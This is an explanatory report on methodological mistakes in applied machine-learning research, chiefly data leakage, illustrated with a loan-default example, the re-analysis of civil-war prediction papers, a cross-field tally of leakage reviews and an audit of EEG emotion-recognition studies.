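# Common Mistakes in Applied Machine Learning Research and How Often They Occur

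## How a machine-learning result is produced and where it can go wrong

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which a program derives a rule, called a model, from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Applied machine learning research uses models to answer questions in other fields, such as whether a country will fall into civil war or whether a chest scan shows COVID-19. As evidence, a paper usually reports a score for how often the model is right on cases whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers then infer that it will do about as well on new cases.

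That inference fails often enough that several researchers have catalogued the reasons. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, sort the mistakes by stage (design, data collection or evaluation) and admit that every one of them has come up in their own work. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) is a guide for research students, written as dos and don'ts. Azar, Tronchin and colleagues (2025), in *From Promise to Practice*, list fourteen pitfalls gathered from about 60 papers that discuss such problems. They did not audit those papers for mistakes, but they did check 126 randomly chosen papers on image segmentation (dividing a picture into its parts) and found many of them unclear about how the pitfalls had been handled.

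All three catalogues are arranged roughly in the order in which the work on a project happens. An invented project can illustrate this order. A research group has a lender's records and wants to predict which loans will default.

### The problem, the data and the labels

The group first has to decide what to predict. "Default" could mean one missed payment or a debt that the lender has written off, and a model that predicts missed payments well may be useless for predicting write-offs. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) covers reviews of errors in 17 fields, and one problem those reviews report is an outcome that is a poor proxy for the thing under study. Another mistake at this stage is to ignore the stakeholders, meaning anyone who will use the system or be affected by its decisions, which here includes the applicants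 as well as the loan officers. Lones advises talking early to people who know the field, partly because they can tell when an opaque model is the wrong tool. He gives the examples of medical and financial decisions, where somebody will need to understand how the model reached its answer.

Researchers next collect the data and represent each loan as a row of features, the information a model uses to make its prediction, such as income, loan size and earlier arrears. The danger at this step is sampling bias, a mismatch between the data they collect and the cases they make claims about. A lender has repayment records only for people it lent money to, so claims about all applicants based on those records go beyond the data.

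Data can also carry a social bias, a systematic disadvantage to a group of people that a model picks up from its data, labels or design. If loan officers used to give one neighbourhood worse terms, more people there may have defaulted because of those terms, and a model trained on those loans will disadvantage the neighbourhood again. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data that predicts the answer but has nothing to do with the task. Biderman and Scheirer describe research that seemed to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. The "criminal" pictures were police mugshots and the others were ordinary photos from the web, and a later analysis showed that this difference completely explained the results.

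Every row also needs a label, which is the answer the model learns from and is scored against. For the loans, the label is "defaulted" or "repaid". Loan labels come from the accounts, but in many projects a person has to judge each item. Biderman and Scheirer complain that nearly all commonly used datasets have only one label from one person per item, so they don't show which items were hard to label. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) points out that labels in malware research often come from outside services that do not always agree. A label error is a label that a more careful check shows to be wrong. In training data it teaches the model something false, and in test data it marks a right answer as wrong.

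### Splitting, training and choosing a version

A sufficiently complex model can memorise its training data without learning patterns that apply to new data, so the group must keep some loans out of training. Researchers usually split the data into three parts: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose between versions of it, and a test set for the final score. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation, which means splitting the data into several parts, commonly ten, and testing on each part in turn with a model trained on the others.

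How to split the data depends on what will be new when someone uses the model. If some borrowers have several loans, a random split puts some borrowers' loans in both the training and test sets, and the model can do well by recognising the borrower. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recording from 30 people. For any claim about new people, that is a sample of 30. Repeating cross-validation on random splits of the segments doesn't help, since it only gives a more stable estimate of performance on people already in the training data. Dates matter too. If researchers shuffle ten years of loans together before splitting them, the model can learn from a recession that happened after some of the test loans were made.

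Both are cases of data leakage, in which researchers build or test a model with information it would not have in real use, usually making its score too high. Leakage can also occur in routine steps of training, such as feature selection. Say the lender's records contain 500 features and the group wants the best 20. If it picks them using all the loans and splits the data afterwards, some of the 20 will be features that predicted default in the test loans by luck, which will inflate the test score. Lones recommends selecting features from the training data alone and, under cross-validation, selecting them afresh in every round. Leakage can occur even with a clean split if the model uses an illegitimate feature, such as the number of calls from a debt collector. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for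 it. They distinguish eight types of leakage.

Most models have settings that researchers must choose, such as the number of layers in a neural network, so they train many versions and keep the best. They should compare the versions on the validation set. Comparing them on the test set is data snooping, a form of leakage in which test data, or data from the future, influence how researchers train or choose a model. Suppose fifty versions are equally good, each right on 90% of loans in the long run. On a test set of 1,000 loans, chance moves each score by about one point either way, and if the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the fifty will score about 92%. (Their errors are usually related, which shrinks the gain.) That two-point gain is larger than the margin in a case Lones describes as common, where a paper reports 95% against an earlier 94% and concludes that its model is better.

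Snooping can happen without bad intent. A neural network starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can give very different results. Biderman and Scheirer note that a dishonest researcher could search for a lucky start, while an honest one who trains the model once may get one by chance.

### Testing and reporting

The group then tests its chosen model on 1,000 loans that it has not used before. Of these, 100 defaulted. The model flags 120 loans as likely defaults, and 80 of those loans did default.

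| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, (80 + 860) out of 1,000, or 94%. Recall is the share of true cases that it flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 80 out of 120, or 67%.

The 94% accuracy looks like the best of these figures but is the least informative, because a model that never flags a loan gets the 900 repaid loans right and scores 90% accuracy with a recall of zero. Lones uses the same proportions to warn against using accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other.

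Most models give each case a score, and the researchers choose the cut-off above which a case counts as flagged. AUC does not depend on this cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case (here a default) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Medical papers often call it the C statistic. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a default and a repaid loan. If "flagged" and "not flagged" were the only two scores, the model would order 68,800 pairs correctly and 800 wrongly, and tie on 20,400. Ties count half, which gives an AUC of 0.88. The model that never flags a loan ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5.

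AUC does not reflect how rare the predicted event is. Suppose the same model is used where only 10 loans in 1,000 default, and it still catches 80% of defaults and flags 40 in every 900 good loans. It will then flag 8 defaults and 44 good loans. Its AUC is still 0.88 and its accuracy has risen to 95%, but its precision has dropped to 15%, so a loan officer who acts on the flags will be wrong most of the time. Arp and colleagues call neglecting this effect the base rate fallacy, and recommend precision and recall for rare events.

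Any of these numbers needs to be compared with a baseline, the result of a simpler or older method. Leaving out the baseline, or choosing a weak one, can make almost any method look like progress. Biderman and Scheirer give the example of neural architecture search, in which a computer looks for the best wiring of a neural network. Xie and colleagues wired networks at random instead, and some of these matched the best published results. Of the 144 papers that then cited this work, more than three quarters cited it as evidence that architecture search is effective. Many fields compare methods on a benchmark, a shared dataset and scoring rule, which makes comparison easier but also means that a whole community tests on the same data repeatedly.

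The last step is writing up. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) list problems that tend to occur at this stage: authors leave out details of the model or training, don't say how they computed the score, or report only the best of many runs. Some also "spin" their results by drawing conclusions that go further than the results do. According to their overview, when biomedical authors recommend a model for the clinic or for a different population, they have validated it for that use only about 15% of the time. Even with correct arithmetic, the loan group could go wrong here by reporting the 94% accuracy and leaving out the 90%.

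### What counts as leakage

Researchers disagree about what counts as "leakage". *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising prediction models in health care, uses the word narrowly, for data from a model's development that end up in its evaluation. An older definition by Kaufman and colleagues, which *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeats, covers any information about the outcome that would not legitimately be available at the moment of prediction. The debt collector's calls are leakage under Kaufman's definition even if no loan appears in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition is broader still and includes sampling bias in the test set, which they acknowledge earlier work did not include. So if researchers test a model on patients from one hospital and make claims about all hospitals, Kapoor and Narayanan can call it leakage,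 while Moons and colleagues would see a different problem.

The term "snooping" is also used inconsistently. Arp and colleagues use it for training a model with data that would not normally be available in practice, and they divide it into three kinds: using the test set before the final evaluation, ignoring time order, and cleaning the data with knowledge that nobody would have in practice. They call tuning on the test data a special case of snooping but also count it as a separate mistake. Even engineers who build the same sort of system define data leakage differently. In the interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), some meant identical data in the training and validation sets, while another also counted very similar data. "Validation" varies by field too, and Moons and colleagues explain that validation data in medicine are usually what a computer scientist would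 call test data.

From here on, data leakage means giving a model information it would not have in real use, as in the loan example. Data snooping is leakage in which test data or future data influence how a model is trained or chosen, including tuning on the test set. Contamination is leakage in which a language model's training text already included the test material. This report treats sampling bias as a separate mistake, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it in leakage, so their counts are somewhat broader.

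### Counting mistakes in published papers

In a prevalence study, researchers read a set of published papers and count how many contain a given mistake. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* for research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They estimated that about 1,585 such studies had appeared between 2019 and 2023, drew 101 at random, and checked each for nine issues of design and reporting. They found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and one paper had none.

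Because the 101 papers were chosen at random, their percentages can be used to estimate those for the whole field, with a margin of error that can be calculated. About 45% of them used formal statistical inference, so the figure for the field should be within roughly ten points of that. Arp and colleagues hand-picked thirty security papers as representative examples, which gives no such margin. Their percentages describe those thirty papers and only suggest something about the rest.

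Counting mistakes takes judgement. In Arp's study, two reviewers read every paper and a third helped to settle disputes. They graded each mistake as "present", "partly present", "not present" or "unclear from text". The last grade exists because reviewers can see only what a paper reports, not what was done. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, warn against confusing the two. Asking the authors is not much more reliable. The chapter cites a survey in which 43% of 104 trialists said the data analysts in their double-blind trials had been blinded, while 3% of the corresponding articles reported it. In machine learning, Kapoor and Narayanan expect reviews to undercount mistakes, because most reviewers read the paper without opening the code.

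Even if the reviewers are right about the mistake, the paper's claim may still be true. Higgins and colleagues note that the same flaw can push a result up in one study and down in another, that its effect can be trivial or can account for the whole finding, and that a flawed study can still produce an unbiased result. This is why they speak of a "risk" of bias. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), the shifts in AUC range from under 0.005 to over 0.07, depending on the kind of leak. If the loan group reported an AUC of 0.88 against 0.80 for the lender's existing credit score, a leak of the smallest kind would hardly matter, but one of the largest kind would account for nearly all of the improvement. Most papers also make more than one claim, so a mistake may not affect all of them. Arp and colleagues found mistakes in all thirty papers they reviewed and still consider every one an excellent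 contribution.

To find out which situation a given paper is in, someone needs the data and the code to correct the mistake and rerun the analysis. According to Semmelrock and colleagues, only a third of researchers share their data, and fewer share their code. A review of 257 recent machine-learning papers in radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical images, found that 16 shared their data or used public datasets.

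## Civil-war prediction: four papers undone by leakage

Of 15 recent papers that tried to predict civil war, 12 came with complete code and data, so Kapoor and Narayanan could look for mistakes in the code, correct them and rerun the analyses.

Researchers in this field usually predict onset, meaning whether a civil war will begin in a given country in a given year. Each row of their data is one country in one year (a "country-year"), with features such as income per head, population, how democratic the country is, and how much of its land is rough terrain. Three of the four papers use a dataset that Hegre and Sambanis assembled in 2006, which has 7,140 country-years and only 115 onsets. A model that always predicted peace would be right 98.4% of the time on this dataset, so most researchers report AUC instead of accuracy.

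Researchers long aimed to explain past civil wars, usually with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. In 2010 Ward, Greenhill and Bakke argued in an influential paper that researchers should judge such models by how well they predict wars outside the data used to build them. Others then tried more complex methods. A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their answers. AdaBoost trains its trees one after another, and each tree concentrates on the cases the earlier ones got wrong.

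In 2016, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression* that a random forest predicted civil-war onsets much better than logistic regression did. On a test set of African countries after 2000, its AUC was 0.94, against 0.90, 0.83 and 0.69 for three well-known logistic regression models. Two later papers by other teams reported wider leads for complex methods.

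Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) argued in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, the first draft of their re-analysis, that scores this high should have raised suspicion. Researchers have found it hard to predict other social outcomes, such as how children's lives turn out or who will reoffend, even with complex models and a lot of data, so an AUC well above 0.9 for predicting civil war is implausible on its face.

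### The search and its result

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 whose title or abstract contained "civil", "war" and a word for prediction or forecasting. They added papers cited in a recent review of the field, for a total of 124. Of these, 15 predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared everything needed to check their work.

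Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12 civil-war prediction papers they examined, all forms of leakage. These four were the only papers to claim that complex models beat logistic regression, and all had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations. The true number of papers with errors may be higher because, with one exception, Kapoor and Narayanan did not rerun an analysis if they saw no error in its text or code.

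The table gives the scores before and after correction, from *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), the longer preprint of the study. For the first three papers, each figure is the AUC of the best model of its kind. Kaufman and colleagues reported accuracy, so their row compares the accuracy of AdaBoost and ordinary logistic regression.

| Paper | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, corrected | Complex model, corrected |
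|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Wang | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

Reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors, and neither would rerunning the code, which closely reproduced the published results of three papers and the ranking of models in the fourth. Kapoor and Narayanan had to read the code to find them. They therefore call a finding reproducible only if the data and code are available and the analysis is correct.

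### Filling in the test data with the answers in view

Country statistics have many gaps, and researchers often fill them by imputation, which uses a model to estimate missing values from the values that are present. Forecasters must build that model from the training data alone. Muchlinski and colleagues instead imputed the training and test sets together with rfImpute, a program that uses the outcome, war or peace, to estimate missing values. In a test row where a war began, the program could therefore fill the gaps with values typical of the wars in the training data. The random forest then predicted war using imputed values that depended partly on the outcome it was supposed to predict.

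This might have mattered little if the test set had few gaps, but more than 95% of its values were missing, which the 2016 paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data. They created 1,000 "war" rows and 1,000 "peace" rows with a single feature, whose values came from two bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. The curves overlap so much that even the best possible rule would be right only about 69% of the time. They then deleted a share of the values, filled them in with rfImpute on training and test data together, trained a random forest on half the rows and tested it on the other half. The more values they deleted, the higher the forest scored, although deleting data can only remove information.

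The leak also favoured the random forest over the models it was compared with. One of the forest's important features was the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped considerably. Among the filled-in values, they were completely separate, and the peace values fell within a narrow band. A decision tree can isolate such a band with two thresholds, but logistic regression has one weight for this feature, so its estimate of the risk can only rise or only fall as the share rises. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this happens more widely, because leakage often adds complicated patterns that complex models are better at fitting. If so, undetected errors in a field will tend to make complex methods look better than they are.

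To correct the error, Kapoor and Narayanan replaced rfImpute, which cannot fill a feature that has no values in the test set. They used mice, an imputation program that can learn from the training rows only. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.64, and the three logistic regression models fell to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.54. These corrected scores are poor estimates of how predictable civil war is. Mice gave the same country different amounts of rough terrain in different years, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not endorse testing on data that are 95% missing. The scores do show that this test did not support the claim that the forest was better.

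### One filled-in dataset, three papers

Muchlinski and colleagues had also filled in the missing values in their training data, the Hegre and Sambanis dataset, in a separate step. This caused no leakage in their own paper because they tested on other data. It did cause leakage when other researchers split the filled-in file into a training set and a test set, because the program had used every row, including its outcome, to estimate the missing 17.4% of the values. About half the figures for agricultural exports were estimates.

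Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) trained on the earlier years in this file and tested on the years after 1988. Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original dataset and filled in missing values separately for the training and test sets. The best random forest's score fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while the logistic regression model's rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79.

Wang (2019) used the same file with cross-validation. His best complex models, AdaBoost and a similar method, led the best logistic regression by 0.14. When Kapoor and Narayanan repeated the imputation separately inside each round, the lead fell to 0.01. Cross-validation had also shuffled the years, so a model could train on years later than those it predicted. When they trained on the earlier years and tested on the later ones, logistic regression led, 0.80 to 0.77.

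The filled-in version of the dataset in the shared file also has "peace" for 777 country-years where the original has no value for whether a war began. Kapoor and Narayanan could not find out why, because Muchlinski and colleagues had not released the code for filling in missing values.

Three papers agreed partly because they used the same file. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that researchers who reuse data without checking how it was made can appear to confirm a result independently. Wang missed the problem with the imputation even though his paper critiqued the 2016 article.

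### Features that stand in for the outcome

The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), is mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions, with civil war as an additional test. (This is a different Kaufman from the one whose older definition of leakage many researchers use.) For the civil-war test, the team took a dataset that Fearon and Laitin published in 2003 and used every column except the outcome as a feature. Those columns included counts of the civil wars in progress according to other scholars' lists, so the model could predict a war from another scholar's record of it.

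Kapoor and Narayanan list 17 such columns. Some record war onsets from another list of wars. Others, such as the estimated duration of the war, are blank unless a war began. The remaining four describe population, income and political system, which a war can change in the year it breaks out. To avoid that problem, the correction uses the previous year's values, as Fearon and Laitin did.

Kaufman and colleagues also compared their models with a weak baseline that always predicts peace. They were predicting whether a war was under way, not whether one began, so this baseline was right 86.1% of the time. Because wars tend to last, a rule that predicts the same outcome as the year before is right 97.5% of the time. After the correction, none of the models beat that rule. AdaBoost still led logistic regression by 0.2 points, but the lead disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the few missing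 values, which the original code had replaced with zeros.

Even with the leak, the complex models beat logistic regression by only 0.3 points, a lead that Kaufman and colleagues treated as meaningful without testing it. This case is therefore milder than the other three.

### Eight types of leakage

The civil-war errors fit into the eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish, which fall into three groups.

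| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not cleanly separated | No test set | A researcher scores a model on the same data that trained it |
| | Preparing training and test data together | Muchlinski and colleagues fill the gaps in both sets at once |
| | Selecting features on training and test data | A researcher picks the best warning signs from all years, then tests on some of those years |
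| | Duplicates | The same scan is in the training set and the test set |
| The model uses features it should not have | Illegitimate features | A count of wars on another scholar's list helps to predict war |
| The test set does not match the claim | Temporal leakage | Wang's models train on later years than some of those they predict |
| | Dependence between training and test data | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
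| | Sampling bias | Researchers leave borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

The category of illegitimate features has no subtypes because only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a feature is legitimate. A model predicting whether a country is at war this year can legitimately use whether it was at war last year, but not whether another list of wars includes it this year.

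Kapoor and Narayanan argue that sampling bias should count as leakage because it has the same cause and effect as the other types. In each case, the data contain a link between features and outcome that would not hold in the population the claim is about, and the model's score is too high as a result.

The argument about the cause doesn't fit the autism study, where the score is too high because the researchers removed the patients who are hardest to diagnose, not because of a misleading feature. An unrepresentative test set can also make a model look worse than it is, for example if it comes from a specialist clinic that sees mostly difficult patients. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the four civil-war papers using the data their authors had released, but no change to the code will make an unrepresentative test set representative. Researchers have to collect more data or claim less.

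Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lack of generalisation, not leakage, when researchers test a model on the population they make claims about and it later fails elsewhere. Whether a test set leaks in their sense therefore depends on how broadly the researchers word their claim. This makes sampling bias harder to count than a coding error, but the finding of leakage in the four civil-war papers doesn't depend on it.

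### Eleven wars and no margin of error

Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nine of the 12 papers with complete code and data gave neither a significance test nor a measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Three of those nine also had leakage. Counting the three papers with incomplete code or data, they found some problem in 13 of the 15.

They examined one of the nine, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), in detail. It built a model from features suggested by theories of how conflicts escalate, and reported an AUC of 0.85 for forecasts one month ahead, against 0.82 for the next best model. The test set had 15,744 rows but only 11 onsets. AUC is an average over the positive cases, so each onset accounts for one eleventh of the score. Ranking just one onset last instead of first would have lowered the model's AUC by 0.09, three times its lead.

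Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew many new test sets at random from the original, allowing rows to repeat, and calculated the AUC on each. The 95% interval for the escalation model was 0.66 to 0.95, and the intervals for its four rivals were almost the same. The true uncertainty is larger, because the bootstrap treats the rows as independent, but neighbouring countries and successive months resemble each other.

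AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of peaceful cases wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves. Blair and Sambanis had also smoothed this curve before calculating the area, without saying so, and the lead disappeared on the unsmoothed curve. Beger, Morgan and Ward had raised the same point in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (2021), and Blair and Sambanis published a rebuttal. The critics nonetheless argued that machine learning is a good way to test theories of conflict.

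The small number of wars also limits the re-analysis. The test set of Muchlinski and colleagues had 19 onsets, so each accounts for about 0.05 of the AUC. Both the random forest's reported lead of 0.04 and logistic regression's lead of 0.04 after the correction are smaller than that. The corrected scores support the claim that nobody has shown complex models to be better at this task, but not the stronger claim that logistic regression is better.

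Jessica Hullman (2021), in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a blog post about the re-analysis, wondered what the original authors had meant to claim. In the discussion below the post she distinguished between finding a model that beats logistic regression on one dataset and showing that a type of model beats it on a type of task. The second claim needs much more evidence. She also noted that researchers have an incentive to tune their own model and not the baseline. Here the baselines had a further handicap, since their authors had designed them to explain wars and not to predict them. (Hullman had commented on drafts of the re-analysis.)

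### The authors' replies

Muchlinski and colleagues had answered critics of their article before anyone noticed the leak. In 2017 the journal *Political Analysis* received two independent critiques, one by Wang and one by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, as its editor recounts in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill, 2018). The journal also had its own replicator go through the posted code. Heuberger (2019), in *Insufficiencies in Data Material*, found that the code for the supposed test on new data made predictions for the training data, drew 737 of them at random and compared these with the outcomes in the other set of country-years.

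In their reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues admitted that two figures were wrong and that one member of the team had posted the wrong code and data for the test, then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt both from scratch and got results very close to the published ones. They thanked their critics, praised the journal for printing the criticism, and stood by their findings. In support, they cited the analyses by Wang and by Colaresi and Mahmood, the two that relied on the team's own filled-in data file.

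Muchlinski and colleagues also argued that a failed replication should start a discussion, not end it, because a wrong paper can replicate perfectly and a sound one can fail to. Their rebuilt code turned out to be an example of the first, since it ran and supported the published result but still imputed the training and test data together. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this version of the code.

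The corrected results support their original claim that the usual logistic regression models predict civil war poorly, but not their claim that readily available methods do much better. On their test set, the logistic regression models had corrected AUCs of 0.54 to 0.68.

In their acknowledgement, Kapoor and Narayanan thank Blair, Kaufman, Muchlinski and Wang for quick and helpful responses to drafts of the re-analysis, but do not say whether any of them accepted its conclusions. They do not treat the errors as signs of carelessness. On the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they write that a failure of this kind shows that the evidence is insufficient, not that the claim is false, and that Narayanan has had several such failures in his own work.

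### Model info sheets

One of the 12 papers had more than 10,000 lines of code, which few peer reviewers would have time to check. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", a form of 21 questions that researchers fill in and publish with their results, as a middle way between reading only the paper and reading all the code. The answers have to justify three things: that the test data played no part in building the model, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about.

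They tried the sheet on the four civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed the leakage in each. Two questions are about how the researchers kept training and test data separate during preparation, which covers the imputation errors. Another requires a justification for every feature, which covers the 17 columns in Kaufman's data, and a question about dates covers the shuffled years.

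The people who ran this test already knew where the errors were. To answer the sheet's questions on data preparation correctly, Colaresi and Mahmood, or Wang, would have had to know how another team had filled in the dataset's missing values, and that team had not released its code. Someone who doesn't realise that imputing the training and test data together is a mistake might also describe it in good faith as ordinary cleaning, and then the sheet helps only if a reviewer recognises the problem.

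Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge several of these limits. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, a wrong answer may falsely reassure reviewers, and both authors and reviewers need some expertise in machine learning. They argue that a specific false statement is easier to challenge than an omission.

The sheet also covers only leakage, so a team could fill it in correctly and still report an AUC of 0.85 from 11 wars without an uncertainty interval. Broader guidance followed in May 2024, when a group of 19 researchers led by Kapoor and Narayanan published 32 recommendations for using machine learning in science (Lyon, 2024).

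## Leakage counted across thirty fields

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article, which re-analysed research on civil-war prediction, also contains the best-known figure on mistakes in applied machine learning, that leakage affects at least 294 papers in 17 fields. They collected 22 articles in which researchers had found errors in machine-learning work in their own field, and added up the papers those researchers considered faulty. All 22 articles described leakage, and some also described other problems.

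Kapoor and Narayanan kept adding to the list on the project's website. The May 2024 version, still current in July 2026, has 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The total more than doubled in nine months because they had found more reviews, so the growth is not evidence that leakage became more common. One review of 171 law papers accounts for 156 of the 648, nearly a quarter.

### What the list contains

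For 20 of the 41 reviews, the list gives both the number of papers the reviewers read and the number with leakage.

| Field (year of review) | Papers read | Papers affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroimaging (2021) | 122 | 18 | 15% |
| Software engineering (2018) | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Medicine (2024) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Radiology: COVID-19 chest scans (2021) | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| IT operations (2021) | 9 | 3 | 33% |
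| Political science: civil war (2023) | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Medicine (2012) | 71 | 27 | 38% |
| Medicine (2023) | 65 | 27 | 42% |
| Tractography, the mapping of nerve fibres (2019) | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Neuropsychiatry (2020) | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Genomics (2022) | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| Clinical epidemiology (2019) | 71 | 48 | 68% |
| Molecular biology (2012) | 59 | 42 | 71% |
| Molecular biology (2022) | 18 | 13 | 72% |
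| Computer security (2022) | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Radiology (2022) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Medicine: preterm birth (2021) | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Law (2023) | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Family relations (2001) | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Satellite imaging (2019) | 17 | 17 | 100% |

Kapoor and Narayanan do not add up these rows. Together, the reviews cover 1,014 papers, of which 560, or 55%, had leakage. Without the review of law papers, the total is 404 of 843, or 48%. In 11 of the 20 reviews, more than half the papers had leakage.

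The other 21 entries give only the number of affected papers, 88 in all, and seven of them cover just one paper each. All 21 come from someone noticing a flaw in one or a few studies, and there is no record of how many sound papers they had read.

The list also names the types of leakage each review found. Counting them across all 41 entries, again by simple addition, gives this order:

| Type of leakage | Reviews that report it |
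|---|---|
| No test set | 14 |
| Dependence between training and test data | 11 |
| Preparing training and test data together | 10 |
| Selecting features on training and test data | 9 |
| Illegitimate features | 7 |
| Sampling bias | 6 |
| Duplicates | 4 |
| Temporal leakage | 4 |

These counts are approximate. For example, researchers prepared the training and test data together in 11 of the preterm-birth papers, but the list does not include that type of leakage for the preterm-birth review.

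The most common type of leakage, and the crudest, is scoring a model without a separate test set. All 15 papers in the oldest review, from 2001, made this mistake, and two of the reviews from 2024 still found it.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer one reason why leakage persists in science even though it is well known. In a prediction contest, an impartial organiser prepares the data and keeps the test set from the contestants until the end. A company can release a model on a small scale to see whether it works. Scientists, however, usually have the whole dataset on their own computer while they build the model, and nobody tries the model out afterwards.

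### Why 55% is not the rate for all of science

The list includes only reviews that found errors. If somebody checked 100 papers in another field and found no leakage, that field is missing from both the total and the 55%. The choice of field probably matters too, since researchers are more likely to audit a literature when its results already look suspicious. Kapoor and Narayanan call leakage a "reproducibility crisis" partly because nearly every field that has studied it systematically has found it. That argument is weaker if the fields that study leakage are mostly the ones that have it.

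The reviews also applied different standards. The neuropsychiatry review covered 100 brain-imaging studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. According to an appendix to *REFORMS*, a checklist described below, 45 of them reported only how well the model fitted the data it was built on. Kapoor and Narayanan list 53 papers for this review, presumably because they also count studies that prepared the training and test data together. Studies that report only the model's fit have no evidence of prediction, while preparing the data together may do little harm or a lot. For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan list 22 of 30 papers, although the reviewers found some kind of mistake in all 30.

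Some errors, like those in the civil-war papers, show only in the code, which most of the reviewers did not read. The true rates within the listed fields may therefore be higher than those in the table. The choice of fields has the opposite effect, making the overall figure too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound on the number of affected papers and do not claim a rate. They say the total does not come from a coherent sample, partly because each field has its own names for these errors, which makes a systematic search difficult. The total is sound as a lower bound, but estimating a rate requires choosing the papers before looking for errors, as several later audits did.

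### Emotion recognition: 88 of 101 papers

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) audits studies that try to recognise emotions from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It covers only papers that used DEAP, a public dataset in which 32 people each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated how they felt. The usual task is to predict whether a viewer's rating was high or low.

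Forty recordings per person is very little data, so researchers often cut each minute into shorter segments. This is fine if all the segments of a recording end up on the same side of the split. In 58 of the 101 papers, the researchers appeared to have split the data after cutting it, so that parts of the same recording were in both the training and the test data. In 33 papers they seemed to have tuned the model's settings on the whole dataset, and in 31 they had used test scores to pick a model or its features. In 37 papers they reduced the number of features; they used all the data to do this in 27 of them and clearly did it correctly in only two. At least one of these four errors occurred in 88 papers (87%), and three or four occurred in 13.

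Khan and colleagues took the most-cited journal articles from each year between 2017 and 2023, so the 87% may not hold for less-cited papers. They worked mostly from the text, because only eight of the 101 papers linked to any code. They marked a procedure as invalid when its description gave them reason to think it was, and they admit that this took many judgement calls.

To measure how much leakage inflates accuracy, they put an EEG cap on a watermelon. They recorded it for more than an hour, took 40 one-minute "trials" from the recording and gave each a random label, so that no valid test could do better than about 50%. Their nearest-neighbour classifier gave each new segment the most common label among the five most similar training segments. When they cut each DEAP recording into six segments and split the segments at random between training and test sets, its accuracy rose from about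 53% to over 90%. With 60 segments it was close to 100%. Accuracy on the watermelon data rose in much the same way.

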